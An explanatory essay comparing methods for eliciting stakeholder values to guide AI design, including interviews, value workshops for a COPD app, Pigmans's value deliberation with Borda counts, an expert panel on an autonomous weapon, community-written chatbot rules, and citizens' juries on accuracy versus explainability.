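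The researchers first sorted the answers into benefits, limitations and concerns, and later into five values: informational support, emotional support, personalization, privacy and crisis management. They argue that these differ from traditional values such as autonomy because they come from participants' own experience. But informational support and crisis management sound more like things a product does than values. When a participant said that Zenny should have asked what he was like before giving advice, the researchers treated this as a wish for personalization, though another analyst could have called it respect.

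The set-up also explains some of the results. Yoo and colleagues told participants to ask for advice in all four situations, and they acknowledge that this largely explains why participants sought information. Everyone had used AI chatbots before, so people who refuse to use them had no chance to explain why. Crisis management is the most convincing of the five in this respect, because participants brought up the chatbot's limits in a crisis even though the researchers had left suicide and other emergencies out of the situations to protect them.

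Analysts can also hide differences by using one label for several concerns. Hille, Bleher and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attitudes Toward AI-Based Contactless Sensors in Health Among Five Stakeholder Groups*, held 104 interviews about sensors, such as radar, that monitor a person's body without touching it. They interviewed patients, healthcare staff, researchers, people in politics and members of the public, and identified six core values, including trust, which all five groups mentioned. For some patients, trust in the sensors depended on their relationship with their doctor. Healthcare staff wanted scientific evidence and explanations of how the technology reaches its results. A hospital that published a validation study might satisfy the staff but do little for those patients. Two people coded each interview, and a trial on ten interviews had shown 95% consistency. This is good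 evidence that the coders applied the label in the same way, but it doesn't show that everyone who mentioned trust wanted the same thing.

Interviews can lead designers to reconsider the value they started with. In *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, Auliya, Kudina and colleagues (2026) explored a tool that would subtly alter people's social media data so that political campaigns could not use AI to work out users' preferences. They thought protecting privacy might be enough to help voters make up their own minds. After interviewing 20 citizens and four political actors around Indonesia's 2024 elections, they concluded that voters also needed, among other things, access to diverse information, time for self-reflection and openness to other people, none of which a tool that only hides data provides.

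### Conflicts that interviews leave open

The participants who tried Zenny wanted advice that fitted their circumstances. One had fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain, and could do little with the suggestion to stay active. But a chatbot can only consider such circumstances if people disclose them, and seven of the 17 participants had serious concerns about privacy. One said she would ask general questions about anxiety and leave out the details of traumatic experiences. Yoo and colleagues call this a dilemma and recommend strong privacy protections and user control over stored information. These proposals are sensible, but they come from the researchers. The interviews established that people want both privacy and advice that fits their circumstances, but did not establish how much privacy they would give up for better advice.

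An interviewer could, for example, have asked people to choose between a chatbot that remembers everything and one that forgets each conversation. Their answers would show how each person weighs the two values, but not what shared rule people with different answers could accept. The brain cancer interviews contain a harder conflict of this sort. One caregiver thought the family would have decided against surgery if they had had the model's prediction, while some patients feared that such a prediction would make people give up. If a patient doesn't want to know the prediction but the spouse needs to know it to plan, a doctor can't simply follow the values of both.

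Value sensitive design has a technique for narrowing down options called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour the remaining options that many people like. Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for strong objections at around 7 to 10% of stakeholders, and say that the right figure is still an open question.

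In a typical interview study, one strong objection would be enough to discard an option under the 7% limit, since one patient out of 13, for example, is 7.7%. If one patient strongly objected to hearing a prediction and another to not hearing it, designers would have to discard both "tell everyone" and "tell no one". Asking each patient first might remain an option, but a caregiver who needs the information could object to that as well. The technique also treats objections as fixed, although the patient and the caregiver might change their minds if they heard each other's reasons.

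## Studies that used focus groups and value workshops

In a focus group or a workshop, a patient who fears losing hope and a caregiver who needs to plan could hear each other's reasons. Workshop participants also have to make something together, which forces them to settle questions that a focus group can leave open. For example, people in a focus group can agree that an app should respect patients' autonomy, but they may well find that they disagree if they have to mark on a scale how breathless a patient may become before the app recommends a doctor.

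*Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that used both focus groups and value workshops. The researchers, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, wanted a procedure detailed enough for other teams to repeat.

### From a focus group to a game board

The project concerned Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with sudden flare-ups. Aerial estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and three sensors that measure blood oxygen, lung function and body temperature. It then gives advice ranging from breathing techniques to contacting a healthcare professional immediately. Sending people to the doctor too readily adds to doctors' workload, but waiting too long makes patients suffer.

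The researchers began with a focus group of a general practitioner (GP), a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, who described their experiences and dilemmas. The researchers used these accounts to write three fictional scenarios about responsibility, the group's main concern.

They then used the scenarios in a two-hour workshop to identify values. The three participants were colleagues from the researchers' own institute, chosen because they were available. For each scenario, the facilitator asked how the app should behave and why, and which considerations mattered. Participants wrote their thoughts on sticky notes for five minutes before anyone spoke, so that the most outspoken person would not set the direction. They could also consult a list of common healthcare values.

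One participant said, "A COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough." The group also debated whether the app should send a smoker with severe symptoms to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who might like an occasional visit for social support. One person thought the app should not discriminate by lifestyle, and that smokers who felt judged would hide their smoking. Another objected that an app ignoring smoking might relieve symptoms without addressing their cause.

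The researchers drew ten values from this discussion: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. Participants found it hard to name values and mostly gave personal examples, which the facilitator put into value terms and checked with them where possible. The researchers categorised the rest afterwards, so the names of the values are partly the researchers' own.

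The researchers selected patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare as the values to turn into a specification. They used published literature to break each into "contributors", measurable factors that raise or lower it. Pain and stress, for example, lower well-being. Each contributor had a card and a paper strip with five labelled levels.

A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD then spent two and a half hours with these materials. Each picked the cards that seemed relevant to the app's advice, narrowed them down to three and explained the choice. The group then agreed on three cards and placed them along an arrow on a game board. They put the most important card at the top and left wider gaps for bigger differences in importance.

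Next, the participants put poker chips on the levels of each strip. A green chip meant the app could recommend care at home without medication, a yellow chip self-treatment with medication, and a red chip contacting a professional that day. They could put several colours on one level. Then they considered combinations. In an earlier pilot, for instance, participants decided that moderate pain normally calls for medication, but that a patient who doesn't follow the prescribed treatment should see a doctor instead. Finally, the facilitator asked about exceptions, such as a pandemic.

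The participants considered shortness of breath more typical of COPD than pain, so they wrote a new card for it and borrowed the scale for urgency. They also chose therapy adherence, or how closely a patient follows the prescribed treatment. Ziegfeld and colleagues list lifestyle as the third choice, but elsewhere they write that the group left it out because it overlapped with adherence. When contributors pointed to different advice, the group wanted the app to follow the strictest advice, to be safe.

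An engineer could program that rule directly:

advice = the strictest of the recommendations for each contributor

If a patient's breathlessness gets a green chip and their adherence a red one, the app recommends contacting a professional, even if the group ranked breathlessness far above adherence. The ranking on the arrow therefore doesn't affect the advice. Each contributor the group adds can also only make the advice stricter, so the app may still end up sending people to the doctor for every cough.

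The group also refused to let staff shortages affect the advice, because they thought a shortage should not limit a patient's care. Pressure on healthcare was one of the three values under study, but it seems to have had little influence on the result. A GP who had to see the extra patients might have argued for giving it more weight, but the GP and the GP's assistant had attended only the focus group.

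Ziegfeld and colleagues report several difficulties. The participants had assumed that shortages are rare in COPD care, and one pointed out that their answers might be quite different for cancer. The effect of a recommendation can also reverse over time, for example when a patient first enjoys managing at home and later feels abandoned. The researchers do not yet know how to convert the discussion into quantities for a mathematical model, or how to reconcile patients' priorities with those of health insurers. The study shows that a group can complete the exercises, but it is weak evidence about where the app's thresholds should be, because each workshop had three people and half of the participants were colleagues of the researchers.

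Other workshops aim for less detail. In *Begeleidingsethiek*, a Dutch method whose name means roughly "guidance ethics", stakeholders hear about a technology and brainstorm its good and bad effects. The values come from that discussion, and subgroups then propose changes to the technology, its surroundings or its users' behaviour. Ziegfeld and colleagues found the method useful for a broad inventory but not specific enough to determine how an AI system should behave. It probably suits a hospital that is still deciding whether to buy an AI system.

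### Why a group may bring out fewer ideas, or more

Each member of a group has less time to speak than someone interviewed alone, so each may well contribute fewer ideas. Experiments on brainstorming suggest that groups also lose ideas in less obvious ways.

Brainstorming experiments compare a real group with a "nominal group", the same number of people working alone. The researchers pool the nominal group's ideas and count duplicates once. In a 1958 experiment at Yale by Taylor, Berry and Block, nominal groups produced about twice as many ideas as real groups. According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, a review of later work, real groups also produce fewer good ideas.

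Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming*, tested three explanations for why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. Members may leave the work to others (free riding), fear what others will think of their ideas (evaluation apprehension), or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). Making people afraid of evaluation reduced the number of ideas they produced alone, but its effect in groups was not reliably different, so Diehl and Stroebe doubted that it was a major cause of the groups' losses. When they manipulated blocking directly, it accounted for most of the loss. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* (2019) reports that, in this comparison, groups whose members could speak at any time did as well as people working alone.

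In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that having to wait to voice an idea interferes with thinking of the next one. They tested this by making people who worked alone at computers wait before entering their ideas.

Fear of evaluation could harm a value workshop much more than it harmed the brainstorming groups in these experiments. A brainstormer mainly risks looking foolish, while a nurse who admits to ignoring alerts may get into trouble with the charge nurse across the table. Blocking should occur in workshops too, since participants also take turns. But a workshop may need a few well-argued considerations more than a long list, and the number of ideas does not measure how well they are argued.

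Conformity and rank can also narrow what a group says. In *AI Sustainability in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) warn that focus groups are prone to groupthink and peer pressure and that powerful members can steer them. The workbook offers practical guidance and doesn't measure how often this happens. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (2018) describes a related effect in idea generation, in which members reduce their effort to match the least productive ones. In the COPD workshop, the chips on the board don't show whether the group's shared preference for caution was a considered view or a position that nobody wanted to oppose in front of a doctor with the disease.

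In a group, one person's remark can also remind another of something they would not have thought of alone. *Stimulated by Novelty* (2018) describes how people combine others' ideas with their own knowledge, and how members with different backgrounds can make a group's ideas more varied. In the COPD project's argument about smoking, one participant's defence of privacy prompted another to ask what the app would miss. Groups can develop a shared vocabulary too. The labels on the five-point scales helped the health professionals talk about the same degree of a symptom, and shortness of breath became a card because they agreed that pain was the wrong word for this disease.

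Stroebe and Diehl reviewed remedies for production blocking and found that even the most successful ones only got group members to produce as many ideas as they would have alone. They attribute people's continuing faith in group discussion partly to an "illusion of group effectivity". Participants' reports that a workshop was productive are therefore poor evidence that it brought out more than interviews would have.

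Organisers can get some of the benefits of both individual and group work by having people think alone before they talk. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* describes the nominal group technique, which starts with up to twenty minutes of silent reflection or writing. Participants then take turns offering one idea at a time, without discussion, until nobody has more. The group clarifies the ideas, and members vote by ranking or rating them. People still wait their turn, but they can write down an idea before they forget it. The COPD workshops had a similar silent start, but the game-board session ended in consensus. A private rating at the end would have shown whether all three participants wanted the strictest advice to win.

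### How well studies describe their workshops

Other teams can only judge how a workshop was run if its organisers report it. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications on participatory AI, meaning projects that involve stakeholders in designing an AI system, and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of them. They complained that researchers often mentioned "participatory design workshops" but said little about the tactics they used, so readers could not tell how a workshop had dealt with conflicting values or whether it had worked better than ordinary focus groups and interviews.

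The interviews help explain what else the publications left out. The people who ran a project usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each one had and whether the group had to reach a consensus. Their employers often limited what they could decide. Some public agencies, for example, had a legal mandate to use an AI tool, so stakeholders could discuss only how to use it. Projects short of time also used stand-ins for stakeholders. One asked educators to imagine themselves as children to design educational AI. Similarly, in the COPD project, the researchers' colleagues took the place of patients and doctors.

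An enlarged version of the analysis, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), covers 80 papers. Researchers elicited preferences or values in 68 of them, and in 57 of those they engaged with stakeholders only once. Stakeholders influenced the user interface in every project, but only eight projects let them give input on the model itself, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds. In a warning system, for example, nurses might choose the colour of an alert but not how often it goes off.

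Later reviews give little sign that descriptions have improved:

- Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects had recruited participants and found that many had not documented it well enough for others to reproduce. One researcher they interviewed said of recruitment that "a lot of it is vibes".
- Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies of AI that helps clinical staff make decisions. Most gave little information about power relations, possible biases or the burden on participants. In one exception, the researchers held separate sessions for physicians and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy.
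- Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found uneven documentation. Participation shaped the formulation of the problem in 85 projects, but model training in only 16 and model development in nine.

These reviews could have missed a recent improvement. Rambach and colleagues included studies from 2012 onwards but did not compare older with newer ones. Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, so the catalogue cannot show how many projects lack one. Researchers know less about companies than about universities. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) summarises a study in which practitioners rarely reported public participation at their workplaces. Still, a typical workshop paper in 2026 probably has much the same gaps as one from 2021. The COPD paper has fewer gaps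 than most, since it gives the questions, timings, materials and participants' professions.

In six of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, clinical staff influenced the model itself by helping to identify which variables the developers should use to train it. But identifying useful variables doesn't settle which errors matter most, and fairness and bias rarely came up in the studies.

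### From elicited values to system behaviour

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, argue that value-oriented methods elicit values well but lack mechanisms for building them into a system. They criticise value sensitive design for leaving values largely qualitative and for focusing on the period before deployment. They also object that the dams and flows technique adds up stakeholders' responses without considering differences in power. A junior nurse's strong objection would count the same as a hospital director's, although the nurse may have no other way to influence the decision.

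Herrmann and colleagues are right that there is no general procedure for turning values into design changes, but the broader criticism goes somewhat too far. The web browser team that Friedman and colleagues describe did turn informed consent into changes in how the browser handled cookies. However, the designers worked out how to do this for their own project, and a team building a medical app could not simply follow the same steps.

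They propose five requirements for systems whose acceptance depends on stakeholders' values. The COPD method predates these requirements, but it is still useful to check how well it meets them.

| Requirement | What the COPD method achieves |
|---|---|
| Capture the diversity of stakeholders' values | Little: three people took part in each workshop, and no insurer attended |
| Make values explicit and traceable | Much: a reader can follow a value to a contributor, a level and a recommendation |
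| Support negotiation of trade-offs | Some: participants discussed combinations and exceptions, but the facilitator did not raise the value conflicts from the earlier workshop |
| Evaluate how the system's behaviour realises the values | Nothing yet: the researchers did not build the rules into the app |
| Adapt the system as values change | Nothing yet: the researchers envisage a feedback system but have not tested one |

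The method's main achievement is traceability. If a patient asks why the app recommended a doctor, the developers could point to a red chip and the group's reasons for placing it. This answers part of the criticism, because the method turns a word like "well-being" into something software can do. But the researchers chose the three values and took nearly all the contributors from the literature, whereas Herrmann and colleagues want stakeholders to define what a value means in their own setting.

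The lack of evaluation is more serious, because participants cannot easily foresee what their rules will do. The health professionals agreed that the strictest advice should take priority, but they did not know how many patients this would send to a doctor each week. The developers could estimate the number by applying the rules to past patient records, as the CHARTwatch team used past data to tune its threshold, and then report it to the group. If the rules led to forty extra appointments a week at a practice that can offer ten, the participants would have to reconsider their rule or explain which thirty patients should wait.

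## Studies that used value deliberation over scenarios

The health professionals who wanted the COPD app to follow the strictest advice judged that rule once. In a value deliberation, they would have judged it again after discussing the values behind it, and might have changed their minds.

In *Value Deliberation*, Pigmans (2020) developed a process of this kind for Dutch water policy. One dispute that motivated it began when heavy rain kept flooding Eindhoven. Policymakers wanted to widen the river before it reached the city, but much of the land belonged to farmers and others who weren't being flooded. The plan stalled for more than a decade, and some of those involved refused to speak to each other directly. Pigmans thought they might get further by discussing the values behind their preferences than by bargaining over their interests.

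### Pigmans's eight steps

1. The group settles on four or five options. The organisers can supply some of them and the participants can add others, but "do nothing" should always be included.
2. The participants write down arguments for and against each option.
3. Each person ranks the options in secret.
4. Each person names the values they consider relevant to each option, either freely or with the help of a list.
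5. The group discusses these values. The facilitator asks who wrote a value down, why, and whether everyone agrees that it matters.
6. Each person ranks the options again.
7. The group compares the two rankings and discusses any changes.
8. The participants say what they thought of the process and whether it affected them.

A session takes about two hours, with only twenty minutes for the discussion in step 5. Pigmans recommends groups of five to ten. Four people can easily split into two camps, and with more than ten the facilitator struggles to give everybody a turn.

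The repeated ranking comes from the Delphi method, in which researchers send experts a questionnaire, summarise the answers, and send the summary back with much the same questions. The experts stay anonymous to each other, and the researchers repeat the rounds to build a consensus. Pigmans kept the repeated measurement and the secret answers but had participants talk to each other directly, because the aim was for them to understand each other's positions, whether or not they agreed.

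Pigmans worried that a group under pressure to agree may reach a "faux consensus" that ignores members who still disagree. In *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*, Van der Veek (2026) repeats a similar criticism, that aiming for consensus can make people conform. But developers need more than mutual understanding, because nurses and palliative care doctors may understand each other and still want different alert thresholds, and the software can only have one.

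The Delft Design for Values Institute, which publishes Pigmans's materials for organisers, advises using the process when the options are distinct and the participants are willing to listen to each other and treat each other as equals. The people in the Eindhoven dispute who refused to speak to each other might not have met the second condition.

The political scientist James Fishkin lists five conditions for legitimate deliberation:

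- **Information:** participants have accurate and relevant data.
- **Substantive balance:** they compare positions by the evidence for each.
- **Diversity:** the discussion covers every major position that the public holds on the matter.
- **Conscientiousness:** participants sincerely weigh the arguments.
- **Equal consideration:** they judge a view by the evidence, not by who holds it.

Pigmans's process allows all five conditions to be met but can't guarantee any of them. Organisers can hand out information and invite people who disagree, and a secret ranking protects, for example, a junior nurse who disagrees with a consultant. But a facilitator can only ask people to weigh arguments sincerely, not make them do it.

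### Deliberations with open options and values

Pigmans first tried the process in 2017 with employees of two Dutch water organisations. Six people at a research institute discussed sinking land, and ten at a water board discussed medicines that end up in the water system. The organisers brought some options, and each group added two more. The participants had no list or definition of values to work from. They wrote down single words such as "safety", worries about the economy, and whole sentences about the water board's place in society.

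One value raised at the water board was "Gaia", the idea that the earth is a living organism. Some participants defended it strongly and others disputed it. They had come as representatives of the board, but they began to talk about their children's future and their elderly parents. An organiser listing values for water policy would probably not have thought of Gaia, and without it the conversation might have been much less personal.

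Pigmans also publishes individual rankings, which show changes that don't appear in the group results. At the research institute, all six people changed their rankings, but the group's overall order stayed the same. At the water board, seven of the nine people with published rankings put option A first before the discussion, and only one did afterwards. One participant said they had first asked what was most practical, and then realised that "we are really going the wrong way".

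This is a substantial change, and the participant's explanation makes it plausible that the discussion contributed to it. But these were groups of colleagues. Pigmans also had no control group that ranked the options twice without discussing values, so some participants might have changed their rankings only because they had more time to think.

### How a Borda count turns rankings into a group order

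Pigmans combines the individual rankings with a Borda count. With four options, each person's favourite gets four points, the next gets three, then two, then one. The option with the most points comes first. For any number of options n, the rule is:

score(option) = Σ (n + 1 − rank), added up over all participants

This way of counting rankings favours options that few people dislike. After the water board's discussion, five of the nine people put option D first, but three put it last. Option C won because nobody ranked it below fourth, although only two people put it first. When the organisers choose how to count, they also decide whether a group should prefer the majority's favourite or the option with fewer opponents, which is a moral question.

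A Borda count can also make a small change look like a large one. In this invented example, a nurse, a doctor and a patient's daughter rank four rules for a warning system like CHARTwatch. After the discussion, only the nurse changes her ranking, swapping her second and third choices.

| Rule | Nurse before | Doctor | Daughter | Total before | Nurse after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
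| Alert the doctor only | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Alert palliative care as well | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tell the patient straight away | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Send no alerts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Before the discussion, alerting palliative care was one point ahead of telling the patient. The nurse's swap moves one point from alerting palliative care to telling the patient, which reverses their order. Someone who saw only the group's ranking might conclude that the group had changed its mind about palliative care, when two of its three members hadn't changed their rankings. Margins this narrow do occur, as in the water board's second ranking, where the last two options finished one point apart.

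### Experts on an autonomous weapon

In a study published in 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology used Pigmans's process to ask experts about an autonomous weapon. In their scenario, an armed aircraft that flies itself is protecting soldiers as they clear a road of improvised bombs. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away. The experts ranked six options from most to least acceptable.

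| Option | What the weapon does | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Also identifies the three people by their faces as members of an opponent group, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
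| E | Makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| F | "None of the options is acceptable" | 6 | 6 |

The researchers invited 33 experts, and 14 took part in two online panels of six and eight people. They came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation. Three days before the session, the researchers sent them a questionnaire in which to give one advantage and one disadvantage of each option and rank the options. During the session, the participants marked the values relevant to each option, discussed them, and ranked the options again. Only 12 responses were usable, because one person did not complete the first questionnaire in time and another finished the second before the discussion.

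Only C and D swapped places in the group's order. The researchers concluded that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but their evidence is too weak to support this. If C and D were one point apart, a single expert who swapped them could have reversed the order. When the researchers asked about changes, some participants said they had changed their ranking on purpose, but most said they had not changed it or had not intended to. The researchers suggest that the discussion led some to change it unconsciously. A simpler explanation is that people don't always rank six similar options the same way on two different days. A control group that ranked the options twice without a discussion could have shown how often this happens.

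The questionnaire may also have influenced the result. The published version lists the options for ranking in the order A, B, E, D, C, F in both rounds, which matches the group's final ranking. If participants saw the same order on their screens, anyone who left the list mostly unchanged would have pushed the result towards it.

The discussion may still have caused the swap, since C and D differ in something the experts argued about. Military participants without expertise in computer vision thought that the 99% confidence made the system more reliable, while a computer vision expert thought that 99% was too uncertain and no improvement. If the discussion moved D ahead of C, the group moved away from the view of the person who knew most about the technology. This is a reason not to assume that the later ranking is better informed, although the group wasn't necessarily mistaken, because an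 imperfect second check before an automatic attack may still be worth having.

The values are more informative than the rankings. Of the 16 values the researchers gave participants, eight stood out as relevant to the options: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. The other eight were fairness, trust, privacy, human dignity, robustness, blame, harm and suffering.

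At the end, participants named about ten values that were missing from the list: distinction, necessity, precaution, human autonomy, accuracy, human competences, the relationship between human and robot, the troops' mental and emotional health, usability, and security. The list included proportionality but left out distinction, necessity and precaution, which are also principles of international humanitarian law. This omission was a serious gap in a study of whether a weapon may attack. The researchers had already extended the list after a trial with eight other researchers, so a trial doesn't reliably catch such omissions. Because they asked about missing values only after the second ranking, participants couldn't include the additions in their discussion of values.

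The researchers also concluded that trust in the system's decisions is crucial. Trust was on the list but was not among the eight values that stood out. The conclusion rests mainly on what participants said in the final evaluation, where one military participant stressed that the right technology depends on the context of the mission. It may still be right, but the case for it would be stronger if participants had also marked trust as relevant.

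Unlike the water organisations' employees, the weapon experts could not add options. Someone who opposed all such weapons could put F first, but still had to rank five weapons they found unacceptable. Nobody could propose, for instance, that the aircraft warn the soldiers and give them time to take cover before it asks permission to attack. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the options in advance limited the participants' understanding of them.

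In a fully open deliberation, participants would write all the options and name all the values themselves. But researchers couldn't combine the results from panels that ranked different options. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to have some groups write the options and other groups rank them.

The researchers chose Pigmans's process partly because they thought it met all five of Fishkin's conditions. Their panels probably did not meet the diversity condition, because the researchers selected people for their knowledge of autonomous systems and set aside no places for the civilians who live along such a road. They accept that people without this expertise might rank the options differently. They also say that the experts gained insight into each other's perspectives, but that on a topic this polarised, the process will not lead to a mutual understanding of the arguments for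 and against these weapons.

### Discussions of chatbot answers with underrepresented groups

Participants can discuss examples of a system's output instead of imagining what it might do. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used this approach to write rules for chatbots. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, wanted to hear from people whom developers seldom consult, so they recruited 44 people in the United States from four groups: women, African Americans, Latina/o/x people and Southeast Asians. They held two online discussions for each group, each with four to six people and a professional moderator.

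Experts on online hate first listed the kinds of harmful language that each group encounters. The researchers then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot to produce conversations on these themes. They selected ambiguous conversations because people have little to discuss about an obvious insult or a harmless reply. Participants rated how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale at home. They then explained their ratings, discussed the conversation for a few minutes, and rated it again anonymously.

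In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate in computer science. The chatbot replies that the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted it could not tell and referred the user to someone who could. A participant also worried that such an answer might discourage people from pursuing higher education.

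Two of the researchers turned comments like these into rules, merged similar ones, and asked outside experts whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said. This produced 38 rules. One is that the chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. A developer can use a rule like this much more easily than a value such as "respect".

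Bergman and colleagues compared these community rules with the developers' rules for three chatbots of the time, Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. About 21% of the community rules, counted by category, concerned impartiality, compared with 4% of Sparrow's rules and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Rules against causing harm made up 11% of the community set but 30% to 73% of the developers' sets.

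Part of this difference probably comes from the conversations the researchers chose. Claude's rules mentioned risks to humanity's existence and the participants' rules did not, but people discussing stereotypes for ninety minutes have little reason to bring up human extinction. The comparison is better evidence of what the developers neglected than of what the participants considered unimportant. For example, participants in nearly all groups wanted chatbots to sound less certain about complex social and political questions, a point the developers' rules emphasised less.

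Bergman and colleagues say that STELA is not fully deliberative because the participants did not have to reach a consensus, though this is not a defect by Pigmans's standard. A more important limitation is that each community met separately, which may have made it easier to talk about discrimination but meant that no group had to respond to another's concerns. Some of the resulting rules can conflict, such as when a chatbot can avoid harm only by being less helpful, and the participants did not decide which should take priority. The published results are also based on the participants' comments rather than a comparison of the two ratings, so they don't show whether the discussions changed anyone's judgement.

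### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanations

A citizens' jury gives people several days to learn about an unfamiliar subject. The organisers select a small group that resembles the general population, let it question expert witnesses, and ask for its judgement on a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 jurors, who spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

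The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and a criminal justice case involving the risk of reoffending. For each use, they chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

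| Use | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the pattern. They thought an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives, and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached one. They also thought a patient who gets a kidney mainly needs to know there is a match. Accuracy seemed less important to them in recruitment because several applicants may be equally good for a job, and they thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision. They also thought an explanation could start a conversation between the police and the offender.

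Developers can apply these reasons beyond the four cases by asking whether the affected person could act on an explanation. A patient whom software like CHARTwatch scores as high-risk might use one, for example, to decide which treatments to accept, so the stroke vote does not show that patients never need explanations.

Running two separate juries was a good decision because it showed how much the result depended on the group. The votes in Manchester and Coventry were similar for three of the four uses. For recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. A developer who had held only the Coventry jury would have been far too confident about what the public wants from recruitment software.

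The contrast between health and the other uses is less certain than it looks from the vote counts, because the jurors heard from different kinds of people. For the health cases, they heard from people close to those the decisions would affect, including a patient waiting for a kidney. For the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the votes. Hearing from a rejected job applicant or somebody with a criminal record might have changed the jurors' minds in either direction.

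The organisers also decided in advance that better explanations would reduce accuracy, and chose accuracy levels that made the choice clear. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model people can understand is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. The juries therefore show whether people would give up accuracy or explanation if they had to choose, but a hospital should first find out whether it faces that choice.

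In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) drew on the juries' materials for five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants also chose between three systems, but the moderators encouraged them to talk about other uses of AI and about what they wanted from a decision-maker. They wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. Accuracy and explanations do not provide this. For example, someone with an unusual medical history may understand exactly why the software ranked them low and still want a doctor who can make an exception.

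The jurors voted on the systems only after hearing the witnesses and discussing the scenarios, so it's impossible to tell from their votes whether the juries changed anyone's opinion. Before the juries, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. In the two health cases, 31 and 33 jurors then chose the unexplained system. This doesn't mean they changed their minds, because the earlier question was about removing human intervention in general and the votes were about giving up explanations in medicine. A juror could easily have been uncomfortable with full automation and preferred the unexplained system in the health cases all along.

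*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a roughly comparable survey, in which people read short definitions and then traded accuracy against explanations for five applications, without days of discussion. They prioritized accuracy, which is similar to how the juries voted on health. People may therefore lean towards accuracy before any deliberation, in which case the juries' main contribution was the jurors' reasons.

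### Whether deliberation informs or polarises

Researchers disagree about how discussion affects people's views. According to a 2004 review by Delli Carpini, Cook and Jacobs, which Pigmans cites, public deliberation can increase people's knowledge, make them more willing to compromise and lead them to more moderate policy choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Both can be true, since the outcome may depend on who is in the group and what information they get.

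Pigmans's largest study gives some evidence about value deliberation, although it was not about AI. On 1 July 2017, residents of Rotterdam met to discuss how to keep the city stable after terrorist attacks in France. Pigmans analysed 61 groups of three to nine people. Each group wrote its own question and four possible solutions, then followed the steps of the deliberation.

Pigmans measured agreement by finding the ranking that best represented each group and calculating how close the members' own rankings were to it. A group scored 1 if everyone gave the same ranking, and about 0.67 if every member had to swap one pair of neighbouring options to reach the group's ranking. The average score was 0.61 before the discussion of values and 0.63 afterwards. This increase is equivalent to roughly one fewer swap for every seventeen people, so on average the discussions hardly increased agreement.

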